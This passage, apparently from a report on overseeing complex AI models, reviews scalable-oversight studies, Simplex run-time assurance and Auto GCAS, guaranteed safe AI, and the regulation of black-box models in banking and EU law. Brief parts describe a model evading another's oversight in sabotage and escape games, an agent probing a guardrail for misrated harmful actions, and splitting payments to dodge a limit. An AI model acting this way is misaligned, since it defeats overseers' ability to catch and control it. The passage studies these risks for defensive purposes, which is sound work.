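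These savings depend on the overseer already having access to the model's internal activity. A developer monitoring its own model usually does, but a customer or regulator who receives only text does not. Even with access, a successful probe shows only that information is present inside a model, not that the model uses it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Removing the pattern a probe detects might therefore leave the dangerous behaviour unchanged.

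### When the overseer is weaker than the system

All these methods may leave the overseer with a monitor less capable than the system it checks. The main objection is that a weaker monitor may fail to recognise what a stronger system is doing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem using four games in which one language model tries to evade oversight by another.

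They gave each player an Elo rating, as the TabArena leaderboard does for tabular models. A player rated D points below an opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of their games, or about 9% when the gap is 400 points. The researchers fitted lines showing how a model's skill on each side of each game rose with its general ability. They then used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if the overseer could work through a chain of intermediate models, each checking a stronger one.

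| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden attacker in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing. The estimates for all four games fell further as the gap widened.

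The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models played roles that the researchers assigned. The coding result is also less worrying than it might seem, because more capable models were more likely to write sabotage that worked but were no better at hiding it. In debate and the wargames, greater capability helped the overseer but gave its opponent little or no advantage. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

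*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models could check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Most checkers reliably accepted correct answers but had much more trouble catching stronger models' mistakes. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weak model often contradicted itself, while the strong one tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

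This difference can make a weaker system safer than a stronger one. Suppose the weak model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, the strong one gets 200 wrong, and the checker accepts every correct answer.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 272 | 34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 128 | 166 |

The stronger model makes half as many mistakes, but more of its mistakes reach the user. At these rejection rates, fewer would reach the user only if it made less than about 39% as many mistakes as the weaker model. However, the weaker model gives 200 fewer correct answers and leaves 272 questions for someone else to handle. Using it may still be worthwhile if an undetected mistake is much worse than a delay.

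When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models under review became stronger and the need for a better checker grew. For the strongest models, checking raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten percentage points with either checker. These models are now old, so the exact figures will differ for current ones.

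### Helping a weaker overseer

Researchers have tried to give weak overseers better evidence. In a debate, one model argues for an answer and another against it, which may expose mistakes the judge would miss alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this idea, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the benefit did not extend reliably to AI judges. In some of the latter paper's tests, the debaters were only slightly more capable than the judges, so their arguments may have given the judges little new information.

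The format can matter as much as the extra information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate, but reduced stronger judges' results by about 3%. An overseer should therefore test a format with the judge it plans to use.

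Continued monitoring can also be cheap. *LEASH* (2026) studied a weak computer-using agent that handed tasks to a stronger one when it was uncertain. The weak agent alone completed 37.4% of tasks, and allowing handovers raised this to 67.9%. Monitoring the work after the handover and intervening at checkpoints raised it further to 73.7%, while the cost rose only from $0.405 to $0.412. The study did not test whether a monitor could catch deliberate sabotage.

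Monitors may also miss problems well within their ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on detecting leaked data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong type for the field the user had requested, like a phone number in a date field. The models averaged 60.9% and the best reached only 70%, while guessing would score about 50%. More capable models did not clearly do better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large difference.

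When told what to compare, the same models scored 99.7% and 100% in two tests. A program of about 20 lines also scored perfectly. For a known danger like this one, the overseer can replace the language model with a rule that anyone can read, with almost no loss of accuracy. The language model is then needed only for dangers that nobody has been able to write down as rules.

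## Can a simple, verified component limit a stronger model?

An overseer who can write a danger down as a rule may not have to choose one model for everything. The stronger model can do the work, and a simple component can take over when the stronger model is about to break the rule. Lui Sha (2001) proposed this design to make complex software more reliable, and called it "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers call it the Simplex architecture.

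*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program first and checks whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

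Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 comparisons with a typical fast method and up to 499,500 with bubble sort, a slow one. Checking the result takes 999. If the fast program gets one list in 100 wrong and bubble sort redoes those lists, the average is about 16,000 comparisons per list. The user always gets a correct list, with about a thirtieth of the work of using bubble sort every time.

Even for sorting, the obvious check, that the list is in order, is incomplete because it would accept a list with items missing. Sha's design therefore also stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items.

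### A car approaching a wall

Sha's solution for checking a steering or braking command is to ask whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. A computer can't check the command as it would a sorted list, because there may be no single correct command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable.

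Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake as hard as possible. A car moving at *v* m/s that decelerates at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. Its state is recoverable if that distance is no more than the distance to the wall.

The car is travelling at 24 metres per second (about 86 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 36 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates where the network's next command would put the car.

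1. At 40 metres from the wall, the network's command is to hold the same speed. That would leave the car 37.6 metres away, which is enough to stop, so the monitor allows it.
2. At 37.6 metres, the network's command is the same. That would leave only 35.2 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and switches to the brakes.
3. The car stops 1.6 metres from the wall.

The proof does not depend on anything inside the network, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can replace or retrain the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. Even a malicious network could not drive the car into the wall. The overseer gives up performance only when the monitor intervenes, whereas using an interpretable model for everything might reduce accuracy across all cases.

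However, the proof depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 72 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would switch 37.6 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 60 km/h. Damage can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail when a physical fault changes how the system behaves.

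Engineers could always assume a wet road, but the monitor would then limit the car to about 18 metres per second at 40 metres from the wall, even in dry weather. A better estimate of the recoverable region would give the network more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this estimate as a constraint on any safe switching rule.

The monitor and the simple controller must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor removes the protection. One remedy is physical separation. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian rules require nuclear plants to keep their safety systems completely separate from their control systems.

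The fallback controller does not always have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks while the system runs. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands that should end somewhere safe, and the monitor tests the sequence before relying on it. If the fallback later fails to find a new safe sequence, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. In this version, the overseer has to verify the monitor and its model of how the aircraft move.

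### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Engineers call this family of methods run-time assurance. A well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The human pilot is in the role of the complex controller. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service on F-16s in 2014.

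Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the system takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

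AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths. Unlike the 98% estimate, the saves are real events, though some of those pilots might have recovered unaided. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of jet.

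The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and only their third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes and every pilot leaves it on. A more sensitive version prevents 99.9% when switched on, but its false alarms lead 10% of pilots to switch it off. The more sensitive version would prevent only about 90% of crashes overall.

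Hobbs and colleagues give a timing rule for avoiding unwanted interventions, but do not report how often they occur per flight in service. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their choices, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. This rule makes interventions late enough that an alert pilot would already have acted. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that F-16 pilots interviewed during the first year of a field study generally received the system well.

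Preventing collisions between aircraft has been harder than preventing collisions with the ground, because a terrain map does not show where other aircraft are. In the early 2020s, AFRL described a combined system for preventing both as ready for use, except that it lacked a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft. The manoeuvres worked in flight tests, but without that link the monitor could not get the information it needed in ordinary operations.

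### How aviation standards treat it

Aviation has long allowed less trusted software to direct more trusted software. Sha describes an autopilot that must meet the highest certification level but takes commands from a guidance system too complex to meet it. The combined flight control must still meet the highest level.

Testing alone cannot justify putting a neural network in the trusted role. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would need some 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. It is more practical to prove that a small component works and can override the network.

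ASTM International published the first standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017. It covered unmanned aircraft and described a monitor that switches to one of several recovery functions. The 2021 revision refers to aircraft systems generally and allows designs that adjust a command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approach a near-term route to certifying complex controllers, but not a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

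They also advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller would meet the requirements alone. The extra parts cost money, need testing, and add ways for the system to fail or be attacked. Rudin's argument for interpretable models therefore still applies wherever such a model is accurate enough. The case for adding a monitor is strongest when the task is dangerous and only a complex model can do it well.

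### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. For the car, the world model is the braking equation, the specification is that the car never touches the wall, and the proof that the switching rule works serves as the verifier.

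The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. In the worst case, the overall risk is then about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly reduce it, so an overseer would do better to improve the world model.

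*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the system's memory or through how it evaluates and carries out plans. Prediction tests also may not reveal what a model has failed to learn, as with the network that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity. This is a reason for caution about using a learned world model to forecast the effects of new actions.

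Dalrymple and colleagues address part of this problem in their definition. The world model needs to describe only the effects relevant to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes, as the wet-road assumption does for the car. They also allow a set of world models or specifications instead of just one, so an overseer could require an action to be safe under all of them. This protects against a mistake only if at least one model in the set includes the danger.

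*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) answers the objection that learned models are too opaque to verify. It proposes that an agent learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that measure how much the simplification distorts the original, and others that guarantee safe improvements to an agent's behaviour. These results suggest that the parts can work, but the paper presents the whole system as a vision. In 2026, no guaranteed safe AI system for a general-purpose agent had a record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

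### Scientist AI as a guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of monitor, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action might cause, and the system would block or replace the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. Developers could also use it to test an agent for dangerous cases before release.

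The guardrail is Bayesian, meaning it weights several theories by their probability. Suppose it gives 98% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, and 2% to a theory on which the chance is 50%. The combined risk is just over 1%. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1% would block the action, while one that used only the most probable theory would allow it. This is a sensible way to handle several explanations that fit the same data, provided the guardrail includes the dangerous theory and gives it a realistic probability.

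A Scientist AI would not be a simple, verified component. It would have to understand the agent's plans, so it might be as hard to inspect as the agent, and it could share the weaknesses of language-model monitors. It also lacks a proof, like the car monitor's, that it would work even against a malicious controller. An agent could try to evade the Scientist AI by searching for harmful actions that it wrongly rated as safe.

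Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They call for more research into whether the guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals, but argue that it is still a valuable extra line of defence. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent, and suggest starting with an agent made from a Scientist AI. The proposal is therefore better suited to reducing risk than to justifying the release of an agent that would otherwise be too dangerous.

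### When a monitor can take over

Auto GCAS works because engineers can define a crash, a pull-up usually prevents one, and the system can predict the danger in time. For many harms from general AI, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

The monitor first needs a definition of harm that it can apply. This is relatively easy in Sha's example of a patient who controls a painkiller pump, because doctors can set a maximum dose without knowing why the patient keeps pressing the button. It is much harder to define when an AI's advice becomes manipulative. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but it may be wrong. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft by itself, took over after a sudden loss of cabin pressure, but Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed first time* reports that the pilots were not incapacitated. The mistake did no harm because the crew could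 let the system land the plane. A similar mistake would matter more if the fallback were dangerous.

Stopping is a good fallback for a car in a laboratory. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a test track where the software stopped small cars whenever their positions were uncertain. But an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without either the old or the new copy. Blocking can also come too late, since nobody can recall a secret once an agent has published it.

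An overseer can sometimes create the missing conditions. The hospital could keep the old records until the transfer is complete, so that stopping partway is safe. A bank could hold an agent's payments for a day to give the monitor time to check them. The bank would still need to choose its payment limit carefully. An agent could get around a limit of $10,000 per payment by sending 20 payments of $9,000, but a daily limit of $10,000 would stop it after the first. Neither limit would check whether the agent was paying the right person.

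## What do regulators require of complex models?

A bank can decide for itself how to limit an agent's payments, but for many other models it also has to satisfy a regulator. Few of the regulators' rules forbid black boxes. The rules differ in what they require and in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Area | Main demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital models at large euro-area banks | Justify the complexity | Supervisor's expectations, not binding in themselves |
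| Models at US banks | Show that the model works | Guidance, not enforceable |
| Automated credit decisions in the EU | Explain the decision to the person affected | Binding |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Inform users and allow human oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Critical aircraft software | Provide evidence of safe design | Needed for certification |

### Rules that favour simple models

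*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviews how financial regulators treat models that are hard to explain. The strictest rule it describes, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, says that a firm must not consider another company's model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Taken literally, this would exclude almost any commercial language model, but the rule depends on what the firm understands, not on the type of model.

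The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. For example, a traditional model might set a home insurance premium at €500 and a complex model might set it at €900. If an underwriter finds that old wiring explains the difference, the insurer can add the age of the wiring to the traditional model. The insurer then gains some of the complex model's accuracy while still setting every premium with a model that staff can understand.

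The Basel Committee sets international banking standards. Its Basel III reforms withdrew the most advanced modelling options for some types of risk, regardless of how well a bank could explain its model.

### Justifying complexity

Banks must hold capital, their own funds, to absorb losses. With permission, they can calculate the required amount using their own models, so a model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold too little. In July 2025, the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to these models, and the June 2026 edition keeps it.

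In its guide, the ECB (2026) expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to weigh a model's complexity against the improvement in performance and other benefits, such as more efficient decisions. The guide sets no minimum improvement, so a bank and its supervisor could disagree about whether a small gain is enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers compare a complex model with simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. This would be a better test than average accuracy because a flexible model can lose its advantage in unfamiliar conditions.

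The section does not apply to linear or logistic regression. An explainable boosting machine is harder to classify because it has many parameters and can represent complicated curves, but a person can still read it.

The ECB expects a bank's validators, who must be independent of the developers, to check how much a model's results depend on the randomness of its training. It also expects banks to store the seeds that generate the random numbers, so that others can replicate the model. Suppose one copy of a model gives a borrower a 2% chance of default, and another copy, trained the same way but with a different seed, gives 6%. An examiner could use the stored seed to reproduce the 2% exactly, but that would be no reason to prefer it to the 6%.

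EU law requires banks' risk estimates to be plausible and intuitive. If the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to support its estimates with explanation tools. These should measure how much each input contributes to the predictions overall, and how much the main inputs contribute to each individual prediction. SHAP, a common tool, divides a prediction among the inputs, so a bank could see how much a borrower's income raised or lowered the estimated risk.

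Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation of a model may misrepresent it, change drastically after a small change in the inputs, or be plausible but misleading. The ECB therefore expects validators to review the explanation tools as well as the model at least once a year.

Requiring intuitive estimates would have drawn attention to the pneumonia model's lower predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. But intuition can also be wrong. Dutch regulators, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, note that counterintuitive AI results sometimes turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. Overseers should therefore investigate surprising results before rejecting them.

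The guide also covers models that keep learning after approval. Banks should stop material changes from taking effect automatically, and check whether a series of small updates has added up to a material one. Otherwise a bank could end up using a model that differs materially from the approved one.

PwC Legal reported in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (August 2026) that the ECB had expressly described its supervisory expectations as non-binding. Banks can therefore meet the legal requirements in other ways, but they still need the ECB's permission to use a model to calculate capital requirements.

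### Judging models by their results

American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, treats complexity as a source of risk but does not require simple models. Validators normally examine a model's design, but the agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory.

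The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with actual outcomes. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, it would rarely see fewer than 170 or more than 230, so 300 defaults would show that something is wrong, even if nobody can interpret the model. But many borrowers default together in a recession, so the bank would still have to work out whether the cause was the model or the economy. It also wouldn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted.

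The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's credit-scoring regression, for example, but not a language-model agent that makes payments. The agencies let each bank decide, through its own risk management, what controls an agent needs.

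The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook required a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies say they plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

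### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer sought an explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, rather than just hand over the algorithm, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

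A readable model therefore does not satisfy the ruling by itself, since a list of regression weights would mean little to most customers. A company might satisfy it with a black box by telling people, as the Court suggested, how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company can find this out by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

Such an explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600, and someone scores 570. Paying an overdue bill would have raised the score to 610, and so would living in a different postcode. If the lender mentioned only the bill, the applicant would not learn that the postcode mattered. The Court requires companies to explain which data they used and how, which should prevent this.

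Some explanation tools may also have difficulty meeting the words "actually applied". One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the black box's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's. If the simple model matches those predictions poorly, the company would be describing a procedure it did not use.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. EU countries cannot have a law that refuses access as a rule when a trade secret is at risk.

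### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (Annex I).

The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. For example, a developer who knew that an eye-disease model was less reliable with a new type of camera would have to tell the hospital. When appropriate, the instructions must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people.

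Article 13 requires developers to describe a system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The hospital must therefore know when it can rely on the model, but no one has to be able to read the model's full rule.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. But the experiments on human oversight found that being able to override a system does not ensure that people will notice when it is wrong.

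As of December 2026, neither article applied yet. Developers of Annex III systems originally had until August 2026 to comply, and developers of Annex I systems had until August 2027. Those deadlines have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The amendments that moved them took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the amendments as a general pause in AI regulation.

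### Evidence of safe design in aviation

A bank can test a credit model against thousands of defaults, but aviation authorities cannot wait for crashes to judge a system, so they rely on evidence about how engineers designed, built and checked it. For the most critical software, the DO-178C standard requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and show that their tests exercise every condition in that code.

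This kind of evidence reveals little about a neural network, because the network's code is mostly multiplication and addition. A few tests can run every line without covering the situations in which the weights produce a dangerous command. With run-time assurance, engineers can apply the strict standard to the monitor instead, and the network can remain a black box.

The AI Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on transparency and human oversight.

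### Safeguards in place of an explanation

Some supervisors already accept other safeguards when a firm cannot fully explain a model. The insurance supervisors' association advises insurers in this position to consider measures such as stricter data management and human oversight. If a system might be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person. Similarly, US bank regulators say a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete, provided it adds controls such as limits on the model's use.

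Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose going further by letting a firm use a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. The firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and be ready to stop using it quickly. Automatic "circuit breakers" could also halt the model in extreme conditions.

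For calculating capital, they suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can lower a bank's capital requirement. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million, a bank's black box calculates €60 million, and the floor is 75% of the standard amount. The bank must then hold €75 million. If it actually needs €80 million, the floor cuts the shortfall from €20 million to €5 million. If the black box was right, the bank holds €15 million more than it needs.

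Unlike human oversight, an output floor works even if nobody notices the model's mistake. But regulators can use one only where they have a reasonable standard formula, and no comparable formula exists for many of the decisions language models make.

### The cost of compliance

Financial firms raise explainability with supervisors more than any other AI issue, according to an industry survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. In a survey by British regulators, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies.

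For banks that use machine learning in capital models, the ECB's expectations add work throughout the model's life. Staff who build, check and use the model need suitable training, as do senior managers. Highly complex models may also need more frequent validation and in-depth audits. These expectations don't prohibit complexity, but a bank may reasonably decide that a small gain in accuracy doesn't justify the extra work.

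Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that rules like these could discourage useful innovation. If banks cannot use their best models for capital calculations, they have less reason to develop them for managing risk. But the paper also cites a report by Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that says complex models are not always more accurate. When they are not, a firm can choose an interpretable model and avoid the extra cost of a complex one.

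EU lawmakers have accepted part of the industry's complaint about the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and blames delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for checking compliance. These delays are a reason to give firms more time, but not to weaken transparency. The lawmakers say the changes should not reduce protection, but until the postponed rules apply, people assessed by high-risk systems must rely on other laws, such as the GDPR.

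Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors will also have to train their staff to understand the explanations firms submit, and warn that even inherently interpretable models can be challenging. A supervisor without that expertise might accept a poor explanation of a black box or reject a good one.

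## How can an overseer calculate whether the weaker model is worth it?

The European Central Bank expects banks to weigh a model's complexity against its better performance, but leaves them to work out how. A rough calculation needs four numbers. Let a be the weaker model's extra loss in ordinary conditions, b the loss it avoids when conditions change, and p the chance that they change. Let d be the value of correcting errors that only an audit of the weaker model reveals, minus the cost of the audit.

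On average, the weaker model costs an extra (1 − p)a and saves pb + d. An overseer should accept it when the savings are larger:

pb + d > (1 − p)a, or p > (a − d)/(a + b).

Suppose a bank is choosing between a readable credit model and a black box. In an ordinary year, the readable model loses €2 million more than the black box. In a recession, it loses €18 million less. If the audit is worth nothing, the bank should choose the readable model when the chance of a recession in a given year is above 2/20, or 10%. If the audit is worth €1 million a year, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%. If it is worth more than €2 million, the readable model is better even if there is never a recession.

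The bank can estimate a from records it held back, as long as it doesn't count corrections like the one for asthma as losses. Estimating b requires a test under changed conditions, and in several such tests the simpler model saved nothing. A bank that thinks b is equally likely to be €18 million or zero can use the average, €9 million, which raises the threshold that applies without an audit to 2/11, or about 18%. The bank should also subtract from b any losses that safeguards on the black box would prevent. If lending limits would prevent €12 million of its recession losses, b falls from €18 million to €6 million and the threshold rises to 25%.

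The value of d depends on what auditors would miss if they could only test the black box. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has learned a harmful pattern that would cost €15 million, and auditors who read the model would find it half the time. Reading the model then saves €1.5 million on average, so if the audit costs €0.5 million, d is €1 million. If black-box tests would find the pattern a quarter of the time, reading the model saves only an additional €0.75 million, and d falls to €0.25 million.

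### When the chance of change is unknown

A bank with no good estimate of p can use minimax regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and minimax regret picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) describes such an option as close to the best one under every condition considered.

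| Choice | Regret in an ordinary year | Regret in a recession | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | €2 million | 0 | €2 million |
| Black box | 0 | €18 million | €18 million |

The table assumes that d is zero, and in that case the readable model has the smaller maximum regret. Its advantage is larger if d is €1 million, when its maximum regret is €1 million and the other model's is €19 million.

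Choosing the option with the best worst case, a rule economists call maximin, sounds more cautious than minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains how the two rules can select different options. Suppose the black box loses €10 million in an ordinary year and €40 million in a recession, while a readable model loses €28 million and €38 million. Maximin selects the readable model, which saves €2 million in a recession at a cost of €18 million in every ordinary year, while minimax regret selects the black box.

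However, minimax regret can be too cautious. When the overseer knows nothing about p, it leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of change. If the true chance of a recession were 1%, choosing the readable model in the first example would cost the bank an average of €1.8 million a year.

An overseer can usually estimate at least a rough range for p. Under minimax regret, the overseer should choose the weaker model if the midpoint of that range is above the break-even threshold. For example, if p is between 5% and 30%, the readable model might cost €1 million more on average or save €4 million, so the bank should choose it. If p is between 2% and 15%, the readable model might cost €1.6 million more or save €1 million, so the bank should choose the black box.

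The bank could also split applicants between the models. If it sends a share z of them to the readable model, its regret in millions of euros is 2z in an ordinary year and 18(1 − z) in a recession. These are equal when z is 90%, which gives a maximum regret of €1.8 million. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for this maximum, the product of the two options' maximum regrets divided by their sum, here (2 × 18)/(2 + 18). But the split lowers maximum regret by only €0.2 million compared with using the readable model alone, which may not cover the cost of running two systems. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent such splits.

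Minimax regret doesn't always determine which model to choose. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews a class of problems in which the rule amounts to tossing a coin when the data are uninformative. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that many different rules can be optimal under minimax regret when the data only partly identify each option's effects. Two regulators could therefore both follow minimax regret and reach different decisions.

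### An overseer and a builder with different aims

So far the overseer has had two finished models to choose from. In practice, a company often builds the model, and its aims may differ from the overseer's. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this situation as a game:

1. The overseer sets a rule about what a simple description of the model must look like.
2. The builder studies the data and chooses the model that best serves its own aims while satisfying the rule.

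The overseer cannot understand the whole model. It sees only the weights from a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables, and it can require those weights to take particular values. The builder complies but chooses whatever it prefers for the parts of the model that the regression doesn't capture. Alternatively, the overseer can allow only linear models with a few variables, which it can fully read and control.

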